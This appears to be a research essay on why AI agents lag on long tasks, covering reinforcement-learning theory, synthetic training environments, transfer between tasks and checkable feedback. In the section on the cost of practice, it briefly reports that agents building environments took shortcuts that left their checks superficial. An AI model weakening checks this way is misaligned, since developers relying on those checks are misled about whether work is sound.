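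Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, with good coverage, a total score for each attempt is enough. Their method splits the recorded attempts into two halves. On the first half it finds scores for individual steps that add up to the known totals, and on the second half it uses this scoring to fill in the missing marks. Any algorithm that needs a mark for every step can then use the data. The error in estimating how well a plan will do is at most proportional to

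T^1.5 × √(C/n)

where C is the coverage ratio and n the number of attempts. Doubling the length therefore calls for up to eight times as many attempts, which is a lot but far from exponential.

A simple problem from *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows why this is possible. The learner picks one of two actions at each step and gets a single pass or fail at the end. In the easiest version, the chance of passing equals the share of actions that were right. No wrong action ends the attempt, so random attempts cover every step. With 50 steps, getting one particular action right raises the pass rate by two percentage points. After about 10,000 random attempts, that difference is about two standard errors, and the same attempts also test the other 49 actions. With 100 steps, the difference is one point and the learner needs about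 40,000 attempts.

The combination lock lacks this coverage, since random attempts almost never reach its later steps. But coverage doesn't make every problem with delayed reward easy. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that have to collect their own data. It shows that where coverage is possible, the number of attempts again grows with at most the cube of the length. However, it also gives a two-step problem that can be practically impossible to learn from the final score alone, because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward rule. If the learner sees a reward for each step, known methods solve the same problem with a number of attempts that grows roughly with the square of that complexity.

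### How much one pass or fail can teach

Length has another cost, which Patel pointed out: a longer attempt takes more time to produce the same single result. If attempts succeed with probability p, the result carries at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. That is one bit if half the attempts pass, but only 0.08 bits if one in 100 does. Dividing by the length of an attempt gives the most that it can teach per hour:

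| Length of attempt | Half of attempts pass | One in 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 bits an hour | 4.8 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.08 |
| 8 hours | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| 160 hours | 0.006 | 0.0005 |

A model trained on text gets feedback after every token. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) puts average reading speed at about four words a second, or roughly 19,000 tokens an hour. If each token contained one bit that the model couldn't already predict, an hour of text would provide about 150,000 times as much information as an hour of an eight-hour task that gives one bit of feedback at the end. This could help explain why models learned to write fluently before they could act reliably over long horizons, even if text and records of long tasks were equally plentiful.

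The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, though. Most of the information in text concerns wording, names and other details that don't help an agent finish a project, while a pass or fail result concerns exactly what the developer wants. The learner may also need very little information. Picking one rule out of a million equally plausible ones takes about 20 bits, so 20 results could be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates.

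An attempt also contains error messages and other observations, which could teach the model a lot. But *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes agent training in which the reward is just 1 or 0, depending on the final state.

### Cotra's effective horizon

Cotra's document was an early attempt to forecast when AI would transform the economy. It introduced the effective horizon, which is how much experience a model needs, on average, to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The horizon is long if consequences take a long time to appear, but also if rewards are rare, noisy or heavily dependent on chance. Cotra estimated the cost of training as

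computation = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the model uses per second, H is the effective horizon in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × Pᵅ is the number of horizons' worth of experience a model of that size needs. The computation needed for training is therefore proportional to H.

One of Cotra's examples is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. It would take about an hour of play to see how well the model was learning. For a small model with 3 billion parameters, the formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about $200 million at the price Cotra assumed. Training the same model would cost around $60,000 if feedback took a second, and about $2 trillion if it took a year.

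Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to several years plausible for transformative AI, and called this the largest uncertainty in the forecast. The argument for a long horizon was based on evolution. Natural selection probably improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years, so telling which of two models learns better might also take months or years. In this more precise version of the evolutionary explanation, an old skill is hard to reproduce because each test of it takes so long.

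Cotra also gave reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. Suppose a robot has to walk left for 10,000 steps to earn its reward. Walking is complicated to learn, but the robot gets quick feedback on it. Feedback is slow only for the simpler task of learning to keep going left. If 99% of what the robot has to learn has a horizon of one step and 1% has a horizon of 10,000, the average is about 100 steps. In practice, OpenAI's system for the video game *Dota 2* played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

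Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of delay on its own. Their models labelled handwritten digits and got a reward for each correct answer. The researchers then made the training algorithm spread the credit for each reward over earlier answers too, with an average reach h that they varied from 1 to 256. The amount of practice needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to

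a + b × h

The constant a is the training the task needs with immediate feedback, and b × h is the extra training needed because the model also credits answers that had nothing to do with the reward. Cotra's formula has no constant, so when a is large it would overstate how much training longer delays add. The experiment is also much easier than a real long task, because one answer didn't affect the next digit and the models never had to search for a rare success. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether any realistic task has delays long enough to make a negligible.

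AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* uses Cotra's idea to combine the evolutionary and data explanations of why agents lag. People have an evolutionary head start, and by adulthood they have also practised tasks of many lengths, such as writing term papers and maintaining friendships, while AI models have practised mostly on tasks that give quick feedback. A company can't easily make up the difference, because a billion video games of ten hours each would take ten billion hours to play. The post also predicts that extending agents to longer tasks will get easier, since people handle very long projects by using a limited set of skills to divide them into stages.

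Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the choice of horizon hardly affected Cotra's forecast, and that the main error was underestimating how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for training. Adjusted for better algorithms, the computing power behind leading models grew about 10.7-fold a year, or roughly a thousandfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR's 50% time horizon grew about 200-fold over the same period. Developers would therefore have had enough computing power for that growth even if the amount needed had risen in proportion to the horizon. This doesn't confirm Cotra's formula, because METR measures the length of tasks a finished agent can complete, not how long feedback takes to arrive during training.

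### What each remedy assumes

Marking each step shortens the delay before feedback. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment by Lightman and colleagues, who paid people to check every step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. A checker trained on these marks improved performance by about 8% compared with one trained only on final answers. Such marking assumes that someone can recognise a good step before the outcome is known, which is reasonable for algebra but much less so for the decision to redesign a login system. Cotra compares step-by-step marking to parents praising children for brushing their teeth, which works because the parents already know what happens to people who don't brush.

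A system can also learn a value function, the kind of running estimate that Sutskever compared to emotions. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a checker only on whether complete solutions were right, then applies it to partial ones. If its estimate of the chance of success falls from 60% to 20% after one step, that step was probably a mistake. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding an action for how much it improves the expected result over the usual choice in that situation leads to the best behaviour. Rewarding it for the expected result itself can mislead the learner. These estimates depend on training on enough similar completed attempts, and month-long ones are scarce.

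Developers can also cut the task into shorter pieces. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested methods that learn from recorded attempts, with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many stopped improving well short of the best possible performance, and shortening the horizon helped substantially. This is the best evidence here that length causes trouble in practice even when data are plentiful. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening can discard information that no later algorithm can recover. If a backup exception causes harm only three weeks later, a learner trained on one day at a time can't connect the harm to the exception.

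Practising on shorter versions of a task first is safer when they share a solution with the long one. *TorsionNet* (2020) shows that if a learner opens combination locks of increasing length, up to length T, the number of steps it needs grows as about T³, even if it explores at random. Starting on the longest lock would take 2ᵀ attempts. The method needs a series of tasks in which each solution is the beginning of the next, and few workplaces have such a series.

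The remedy that matters most for current agents is starting from a pretrained model. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the combination lock to show why exploring from scratch fails. If pretraining has already taught the learner to choose the right action 90% of the time, it opens a 50-step lock about once in 194 attempts instead of once in 10¹⁵. At 500 steps, it would need about 10²³ attempts. Pretraining therefore greatly reduces the number of attempts needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the length of the task. This remedy also assumes that the model already has a reasonable chance of choosing the right actions, which fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that RL built on a skill only if pretraining had included enough examples of it.

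### Length, feedback and coverage

Length itself does make learning harder. Longer attempts take more time, and when one succeeds, it is harder to tell which of its many decisions were responsible. In the results with adequate coverage and usable feedback, these difficulties grow in proportion to length or to a modest power of it. Training can still be very expensive when an attempt lasts a month, but that is no reason to think that agency is a special kind of skill that machines can hardly learn.

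The worst results for long tasks come from problems other than length. In imitation learning, error grows quadratically with task length when the demonstrations don't cover the learner's mistakes and those mistakes are hard to undo. RL becomes exponentially harder with length when the learner almost never reaches the later stages or can't tell which of its actions helped. Long tasks at work tend to have both problems, which makes length look like the cause.

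This supports the data explanation but adds that a learner needs results that show which decisions were good, as well as the mistakes and recoveries that finished work leaves out. Evolution had similarly slow feedback, so it may have given animals an advantage in the skills that take longest to test. But the theory includes no estimate of how large that advantage is or how much practice would make up for it.

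## What happens when long-horizon practice is manufactured?

If agents lag because records of long, purposeful work are scarce, supplying such records should shrink the lag. Since 2025, AI developers have tried this on a large scale by building software for models to practise in and by working out what people were doing in existing recordings.

Better agents would fit the data explanation, but they wouldn't refute the evolutionary one, because Erdil already allows that enough practice could make up for the brain's better algorithms. How much practice agents need and how far it carries over to other work are therefore as informative as how much they improve. If agency is an ordinary skill that models have seldom practised, a moderate amount of practice should improve it across many kinds of work, but if agency is hard in itself, developers may have to provide that practice again for each new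 kind of task.

### What a training environment contains

A training environment for a software agent has a starting state, tools, a task and a checker. For the login fault from the first section, the starting state would be a copy of the project that contains the fault. The tools would let the agent read files, edit them and run commands, and the task would be a bug report. The checker would be a set of tests, including some that fail until the agent repairs the fault and others that already pass and must keep passing.

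The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds that an environment also needs rules for how each action changes the state. A simulator of walking has to approximate those rules, but a copy of a program already contains them. Practice on software can therefore be almost perfectly realistic, at least for the parts of the job that happen inside the computer.

Each copy usually runs in a container, a sealed package with everything the program needs. Thousands of attempts can run at once, and an agent that wrecks one copy can start again with another.

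### Planting faults in working programs

GitHub has plenty of code, but much of it doesn't run without careful installation, and many projects have few tests. According to Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, existing collections of practice tasks came from 11 or fewer projects and often took hundreds of hours of human labour. Their method starts with a working program and breaks it:

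1. An agent gets up to 100 steps to install a popular Python project and run its tests. A person then checks the installation instructions, which takes about seven minutes.
2. The pipeline damages the project. A language model rewrites a function badly, a script deletes a condition or changes an operator, or a model undoes an improvement that the project's programmers once made.
3. The pipeline runs the project's tests on each damaged copy, and keeps the copy only if a test that used to pass now fails. About half of the planted faults survive this step.
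4. A language model writes a bug report from the damage and one of the failing tests.

This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time, or less than three cents a task.

Yang and colleagues then had stronger models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the 17,906 attempts succeeded. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, to imitate 5,016 of the successful trajectories, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. The attempts probably cost much more than creating the tasks. Each attempt had a $2 limit, so the total could have reached about $36,000.

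In a smaller test, practising on faults from a simple script worked about as well as practising on real ones, made by undoing improvements. The models scored 8.6% and 9.2% respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. A model that practised on bugs introduced by a language model scored lower, at 5.7%.

Later projects built tasks from real code changes instead. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three agents to turn 6 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project) into 100,000 tasks. One agent installed the software, one wrote tests and one described the problem without giving away the solution. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 45,320 environments on 64 machines in about two weeks.

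| Collection | Tasks | Trajectories used in training | Model trained | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (2025) | 50,137 | 5,016 | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 6.8% to 40.2% |
| Scale-SWE (Zhao and colleagues) | 100,000 | 71,498 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22% to 64% |
| OpenSWE (Fu and colleagues) | 45,320 | About 13,000 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 66% after training |

These are large gains, but all three projects trained a model to copy a stronger one. In the same harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2%, 18 points more than the model that learned from it. The results show that the smaller models lacked practice, but not how the stronger models got their skill. To improve a leading model, developers need RL or some other method that doesn't depend on a stronger model.

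In Fu and colleagues' tests, scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training steps and hadn't levelled off by the end. Image recognition shows a similar pattern. The choice of tasks also mattered. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% after training on their collection and 50.2% after training on an earlier one, SWE-rebench. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 2.6 points.

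### Building small worlds for other kinds of work

Bug repair is convenient because the software already exists. For other work, developers have to invent the setting as well as the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of its models, describes how an agent did this:

1. The agent receives a category, such as planning a trip, then collects relevant facts from the web and stores them in a database.
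2. It writes tools for querying the database, for example one that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task, a program that solves the task using only those tools, and a second program that checks the solution.
4. If the solution fails the check, the agent corrects one of the two programs.
5. It makes the task harder and repeats the process, adding tools when the old ones no longer suffice.

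In one example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without visiting any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant twice. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan together and the attraction less than 120. An early choice of hotel limits what the agent can choose later. The agent needs a long search to find a plan that fits, but a finished plan is easy to check.

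DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%.

The company then ran RL on these invented tasks alone, starting from a version of its model that had not had any RL. The model improved substantially on three tests of using unfamiliar tools, including τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. A sister model trained with RL only on coding and web search showed no such improvement. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the sister model was a separate release, but it is direct evidence that practice on invented tasks can help with tests the model has never seen. It also suggests that practice on code doesn't automatically help with those tests.

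By September 2026 DeepSeek had handed over much more of this work to its models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a model to write tasks, rewarding it for making them difficult and free of errors. For coding tasks, one agent chooses a project and designs the work, and another prepares the container and removes anything that would reveal the answer. Several agents then attempt the task. An inspector checks their trajectories for faults in the environment, and a repair agent fixes those faults. Training required running millions of containers at once.

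DeepSeek deliberately kept the training algorithm fixed for this model, and credits better data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from the later stages of training. Since a new algorithm couldn't have contributed, the report is stronger evidence that environments were enough for large gains than that algorithms matter less.

Other developers build environments for office software and everyday apps. *EnvSched* (2026) lists three collections of 85, 191 and 1,000 environments, far fewer than exist for bug repair. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an environment in which an agent makes slides and a program checks their layout, and also reports more than 10,000 environments for software. *Terrarium* (2026) builds imitations of real apps from web searches and records of agents using those apps.

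Some projects also invent the trajectories. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes generating 161,608 examples of tool use, partly by simulating users who change their requirements during the conversation. Training on these alone, without any dedicated RL, gave a score of 60 on τ²-bench, compared with 80 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The examples totaled about 1.3 billion tokens, or only about 8,000 each on average.

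Simulated users also tend to be easier to work with than real ones. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) points out that synthetic environments usually assume clear, helpful users and stable tools, so an agent gets little practice with vague requests or tools that break.

### Working out actions from recordings

Recordings already contain real people doing real work, but developers have to infer the missing keystrokes and clicks. The model that does this is called an inverse dynamics model, and it estimates

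P(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where oₜ is the screen before the action and oₜ₊₁ the screen after it. An agent has a harder job because it has to choose aₜ before seeing the result. If a menu has just opened, it's easy to tell that somebody clicked on it, but much harder to know in advance that opening the menu was a good idea.

The inference model in *Watch and Learn* outputs the kind of action, its position on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, and any text the person typed. *VideoAgentTrek* uses continuous video, so its model also has to find when each click, drag, scroll or burst of typing begins and ends. *VideoAgentTrek* trained this model on recordings in which software had logged the mouse and keyboard, then checked its output on new tutorials by hand.

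The best-known success came from the video game *Minecraft*. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a 2022 project called Video PreTraining used a small collection of play with recorded controls to train a model that infers the controls from video. The project used this model to label a vastly larger collection of internet videos, then trained an agent on them. The agent learned behaviour as complex as mining diamonds, which requires gathering materials and making a series of better tools. This is good evidence that recordings can teach a task with many dependent steps. But the videos and the test came from the same game, so the result is little evidence of how well the agent would handle a different one.

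Results for computer use have been modest so far. The examples from *Watch and Learn*, for instance, raised general-purpose models' scores only slightly. Labelling errors may be part of the reason. If an inference model labels 95% of actions correctly, only about 14% of 39-step tutorials (the average length in *VideoAgentTrek*) would have no labelling errors.

### Does practice carry over to other tasks?

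Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan disagree about how fast AI will change the world, but in their 2025 conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, both said an important test is whether training on games, code and simulations transfers to messy real tasks such as booking flights. Narayanan said that strong transfer would count against the view that agents have to learn slowly inside real organisations.

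The clearest controlled experiment is discouraging. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model RL in one of four text-based environments and tested it in all four. The model had to buy products online, do household chores, push a box through a maze without getting it stuck, or carry out laboratory experiments. Before the RL, it had learned from expert demonstrations in the laboratory and from its own attempts at shopping and chores. These are its success rates:

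| Practised on | Shopping | Chores | Box puzzle | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 38.3% | 21.9% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Shopping | 67.0% | 17.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Chores | 30.5% | 82.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Box puzzle | 34.0% | 20.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 35.8% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Practice greatly improved the model's performance on the task it practised, but its success rate fell in all 12 other cases. Practising chores cut the laboratory score almost in half, even though the laboratory tasks are like harder versions of the chores.

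Practice on the abstract box puzzle damaged other skills less than practice on the more realistic household chores did. Liu and colleagues suggest that practice transfers better when the agent has to sift through more information at each step and plan further ahead. They tested the first idea by adding irrelevant details to half of the training attempts, such as a kitchen monitor showing a shopping page. This raised scores on the other tasks by 6% to 43% in relative terms, but the model still did worse than before RL in 14 of 15 comparisons.

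Earlier exposure to a task partly protected the model from forgetting it. When the model practised the box puzzle, its shopping score fell by 56% without prior training on examples of the other tasks, but by only 11% with it. The examples included the model's own failed attempts, so even unsuccessful experience of an environment seems to help a model remember how to act there. The training protected only the tasks in the examples, and the model forgot more of the box puzzle.

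Liu and colleagues used a small, old model and one environment at a time, whereas companies train large models on thousands of environments together. DeepSeek's improvement on unfamiliar tools suggests that training on a wider range of environments helps. *EnvHarness* (2026) gives a smaller example of this benefit. On the same new tasks, a model trained on altered versions of two environments did better on three of four measures than a model trained on the originals.

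Pretraining also affects how much practice in one skill improves others. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of RL environments, reports that practice in mathematics, code and science transfers well because pretraining data contains so much of all three. Practice in abstract logic, which is rarer in that data, does little for other skills. Practice only on very hard contest mathematics can even make models worse at simple programming.

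Some apparent transfer may come from learning to follow instructions. Fu and colleagues report that training on bug repair improved mathematics scores by up to 12 points and science scores by up to 8. But they compared the trained models with raw pretrained models, which often answer badly because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. To isolate the effect of bug repair, they would have needed another copy trained on an equal amount of ordinary question-answering.

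### Can agents experiment?

Exploration is a good test of transfer because an agent in a new situation can't rely on practised answers. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach) describes how leading models from early 2026 did on BuilderBench, a test from Princeton. An agent controls a simulated robot arm and has to build more than 50 structures out of blocks. It gets several attempts at each and writes itself notes between them.

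One task is to build a T from three cubes, with two side by side on top of a third. Only half the width of each upper cube is supported, so the cubes tend to slide off. Turning the bottom cube by 45 degrees gives both more support. Claude Opus 4.6 never tried this and kept placing the cubes the same way, on the theory that the two upper ones would steady each other.

In another task, the robot has to lift two stacked cubes into mid-air, which it can do by gripping both at once. Claude planned to test whether there was an invisible platform at the target position, although its first attempt had already shown there was none. When that plan failed, it settled for using one cube as a base for the other, which it knew would complete only half the task.

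Ghugare and colleagues found that agents nearly always took the action that seemed most likely to solve the task immediately. On most of the hard tasks, they never acted just to gain information, even though they could surely have explained the relevant physics. The researchers think lack of exploration is the main obstacle, though agents also tried to put blocks where other blocks already were.

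The models received the block layouts mostly as lists of coordinates, which may have made the problem harder. But they solved some easy tasks with as many as nine cubes, so they could follow the layout to some extent. More important for the data explanation, Ghugare and colleagues didn't test any agent that had practised building through RL. Their results suggest that whatever practice these models had elsewhere didn't teach them to experiment with blocks, but don't show whether practice with blocks would.

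Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at experimenting in Sharma and colleagues' awkward programming languages, where it could run programs without limit, than with the blocks, where it had three attempts. A habit of testing ideas may not carry over from programming to physical objects, or the agent may have needed more chances to test them. Giving it hundreds of attempts at the T would help show which explanation is right.

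### Did reinforcement learning speed up the trend?

METR's time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when companies were starting to expand RL. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, suggests that RL caused much of the change. It argues that companies had spent little on RL, so they could increase it many times over without adding much to the total cost of training. The faster growth should fade once RL takes up a large share of the budget.

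Spending on RL rose quickly. According to figures Patel cited in early 2025, RL cost less than 1% as much as the underlying model. By December 2025, DeepSeek reported spending more than 10% of its pretraining cost on RL. From there, RL spending can grow only about tenfold before it equals pretraining spending.

There is also direct evidence that RL improves agents. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, scores on long programming tasks kept rising as RL continued within single training runs, so those gains did not come from a better pretrained model. Allowing longer trajectories, of up to a million tokens, raised scores further on the longest tasks. RL therefore very likely lengthened time horizons, but it is less certain that RL was the main reason they grew faster, because several other things improved at the same time.

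**Better pretrained models.** Before any RL, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash performed about as well as an earlier model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did at the same stage, though V4-Pro uses three times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of pretraining data. A stronger pretrained model also makes RL more productive.

Toby Ord has argued that recent gains came mainly from letting models use more computing power while they work on each task. This explanation is hard to separate from one that credits RL, since RL is partly what teaches models to use long reasoning.

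Better software around a model can raise its score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. With the same weights, it scored 67.6 when the software deleted old search results each time the context window was nearly full, so that the model could keep working.

The timing isn't clear evidence for RL either. According to the forum post, Epoch AI's broader index of AI capabilities also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. OpenAI didn't release o1, its first reasoning model, until that September. If the change came in early 2024, something other than reasoning models must have started it, but the trend is based on too few models to date the change that precisely.

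The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 estimate shows no slowdown yet. This is weak evidence against a one-off boost from RL, unless companies were still expanding RL rapidly. A better test would measure one model's time horizon before and after RL, with the same harness and compute limit, and repeat this for models from 2023 to 2026. Companies could run this test on the versions they save during training, but none of the published figures comes from such a test.

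### The price of a longer task

Most manufactured practice is still short. The median fault in SWE-smith affects five lines of code. Half of Zhao and colleagues' tasks add 43 lines or fewer, and half change no more than three files. The upgrades in RoadmapBench, which agents mostly failed to complete, typically change thousands of lines. The gains on SWE-bench Verified therefore show that practice can quickly make agents better at repairing single faults, a skill they had already learned fairly early.

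Joining short tasks together is an easy way to lengthen practice. *EnvHarness* pairs two environments at random and makes the agent complete both in one attempt. Skills learned this way cut the average number of steps on long tasks from about 54 to 42. But two unrelated tasks don't teach an agent how an early decision limits a later one. To teach that, someone has to create a task whose parts depend on one another, as DeepSeek did with trip planning.

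Good practice also costs more than SWE-smith's three cents a task. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 building environments, or about $20 each, and another $576,000 running agents in them and selecting the results. They discarded tasks that were impossible or too easy and kept about 13,000 trajectories, at an overall cost of about $113 each. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 software tasks and says the agents building the environments sometimes took shortcuts that made the checks superficial, so developers also have to pay for inspection.

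The work needed for each success rises steeply with task length. A model can learn from RL only if some of its attempts succeed, which is why DeepSeek dropped tasks its model failed 100 times in a row. If the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's simple model, an agent succeeds once in 100 attempts on tasks 6.6 times as long as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon could therefore practise on tasks of about 80 hours. But each success would take up to 330 times as much work as a success on a 12-hour task, because the attempts are longer and nearly all of them fail. Raising the length gradually, as with the combination locks, would reduce this work.

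This evidence fits both explanations of the lag. Manufactured practice has removed much of the shortage of training data for bug repair, and agents have become much better at it, as the data explanation predicts. But a company that can run millions of containers at once could also use that computation to overcome an intrinsically hard problem. The weak transfer in Liu and colleagues' experiment would be expected if models were learning particular tasks rather than a general ability to pursue goals. DeepSeek's results with many environments suggest more general learning, but nobody has yet published a comparable test on work lasting days.

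Narayanan objects that agents can often learn to handle unusual cases only by doing real tasks in real organisations, where collecting experience is slow and mistakes can be expensive. DeepSeek partly avoids this problem. Employees and outside partners use its latest model in their daily work and volunteer records of what happened. The company then builds imitations of the tools they used and recreates the situations in which the model failed, so that the next version can practise them repeatedly. This practice is fast and harmless, but each kind of failure first has to occur in somebody's actual work.

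## Does it matter more whether success can be checked?

Almost all the manufactured practice tasks that improved agents came with an automatic checker, such as a set of tests or a program that inspects a trip plan. A third explanation for the lag is that this kind of feedback is scarce. On this view, AI improves fastest at tasks where a model's attempts can be checked quickly and accurately. Stored data provide some feedback because each recorded action shows the model what a competent person did, but the rules of a game or a proof-checking program can provide feedback without any records.

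The AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025) that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished one. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Wei's essay, also gives examples of the reverse. Checking every fact in an article can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis is easy to propose but may take years to test.

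Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- There is an objectively right answer.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- Developers can check many answers at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks real quality.
- The check gives graded scores, so it can rank one answer above another.

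Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He asks how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts and get a reward for good ones. Where nobody can verify the result, Karpathy expects developers to fall back on imitation or to hope that skills learned elsewhere carry over.

Neither statement came with measurements, and "proportional" has no exact meaning because nobody has a unit of verifiability. The combination lock also shows that an accurate check isn't enough if all failed attempts score the same, so Wei's law depends heavily on the fifth property.

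### Board games without human records

Board games separate feedback from stored data better than any other case. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the game of Go from the rules alone, as follows:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each possible move, along with an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search guided by the network explores the position 1,600 times and produces better move probabilities, π.
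3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term is small when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when it predicts the moves that the search preferred. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.)

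AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which had learned partly from human games. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on records of expert play. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

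Machines have learned to play Go through self-play, even though a game often lasts more than 200 moves and gives a single result at the end, so a long chain of dependent decisions doesn't prevent a machine from learning. But self-play has two advantages that few jobs share. The program can work out exactly what position each move leads to, and it gets useful feedback from its first game, because one side wins even when both play at random. If an untrained agent made random attempts at a software release, they would all fail, and it would have no successes to learn from.

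### Proofs and stories

Formal mathematics has relatively little data, but its proofs can be checked exactly. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its software checks each small step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, had roughly two million lines in 2025. At 20 tokens a line, that is about 40 million tokens, or one for every 22,000 tokens in the code collection The Stack v2.

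In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, the Lean proof had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Anthropic also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

Exact checking makes proofs of that length possible. If a model made one uncorrected mistake per million lines, its chance of writing 17.4 million correct lines would be about one in 36 million. Lean reports mistakes as they occur, so the model can fix them. Shortening the proof is even better suited to training and search, because the number of lines gives a graded score and Lean confirms that each shorter version is still valid.

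This doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of data, though, because Claude's training data also included an enormous amount of ordinary mathematics. Lean also can't show whether an unfinished approach is promising. Proving a famous conjecture requires a person or a model to choose a direction long before Lean can confirm a proof, so weak feedback along the way doesn't rule out success.

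Fiction is the opposite case, because examples are plentiful but there is no reliable way to check whether the writing is good. Models write fluent stories, as the data explanation would predict, but the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose comments appear in the same newsletter, finds it very hard to get good prose from them. Piper gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked what came next. The models couldn't reproduce any of the book's text, so they were unlikely to be reciting it. They wrote better when Piper asked them to predict the scene than when asked to write one.

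If that holds up, models learn more about good prose from pretraining than they normally show. Later training, which relies on people's opinions of what reads well, may even make their writing worse. But Piper's finding comes from one person's informal test, and others disagree about the results. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, called Google's Gemini Neon great at writing, while Piper thought OpenAI's Astra was clearly the best. If they had disagreed about whether a proof was correct, Lean could have settled the question.

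### Working code that nobody wants to merge

Programming allows a comparison of skills within a single task. GitHub contains tidy code, documentation and thorough tests as well as working functions, so if examples were all that mattered, agents should have learned to produce all of these together. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it was, because of weak test coverage, poor formatting or low overall quality.

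This fits the feedback explanation if training mostly rewarded code for passing tests. But programs can check formatting too, so not all of the untidiness can be explained by a lack of checks. A check helps only if developers include it in the reward. METR's study doesn't establish what the agents' training rewarded, and the agents date from early 2025.

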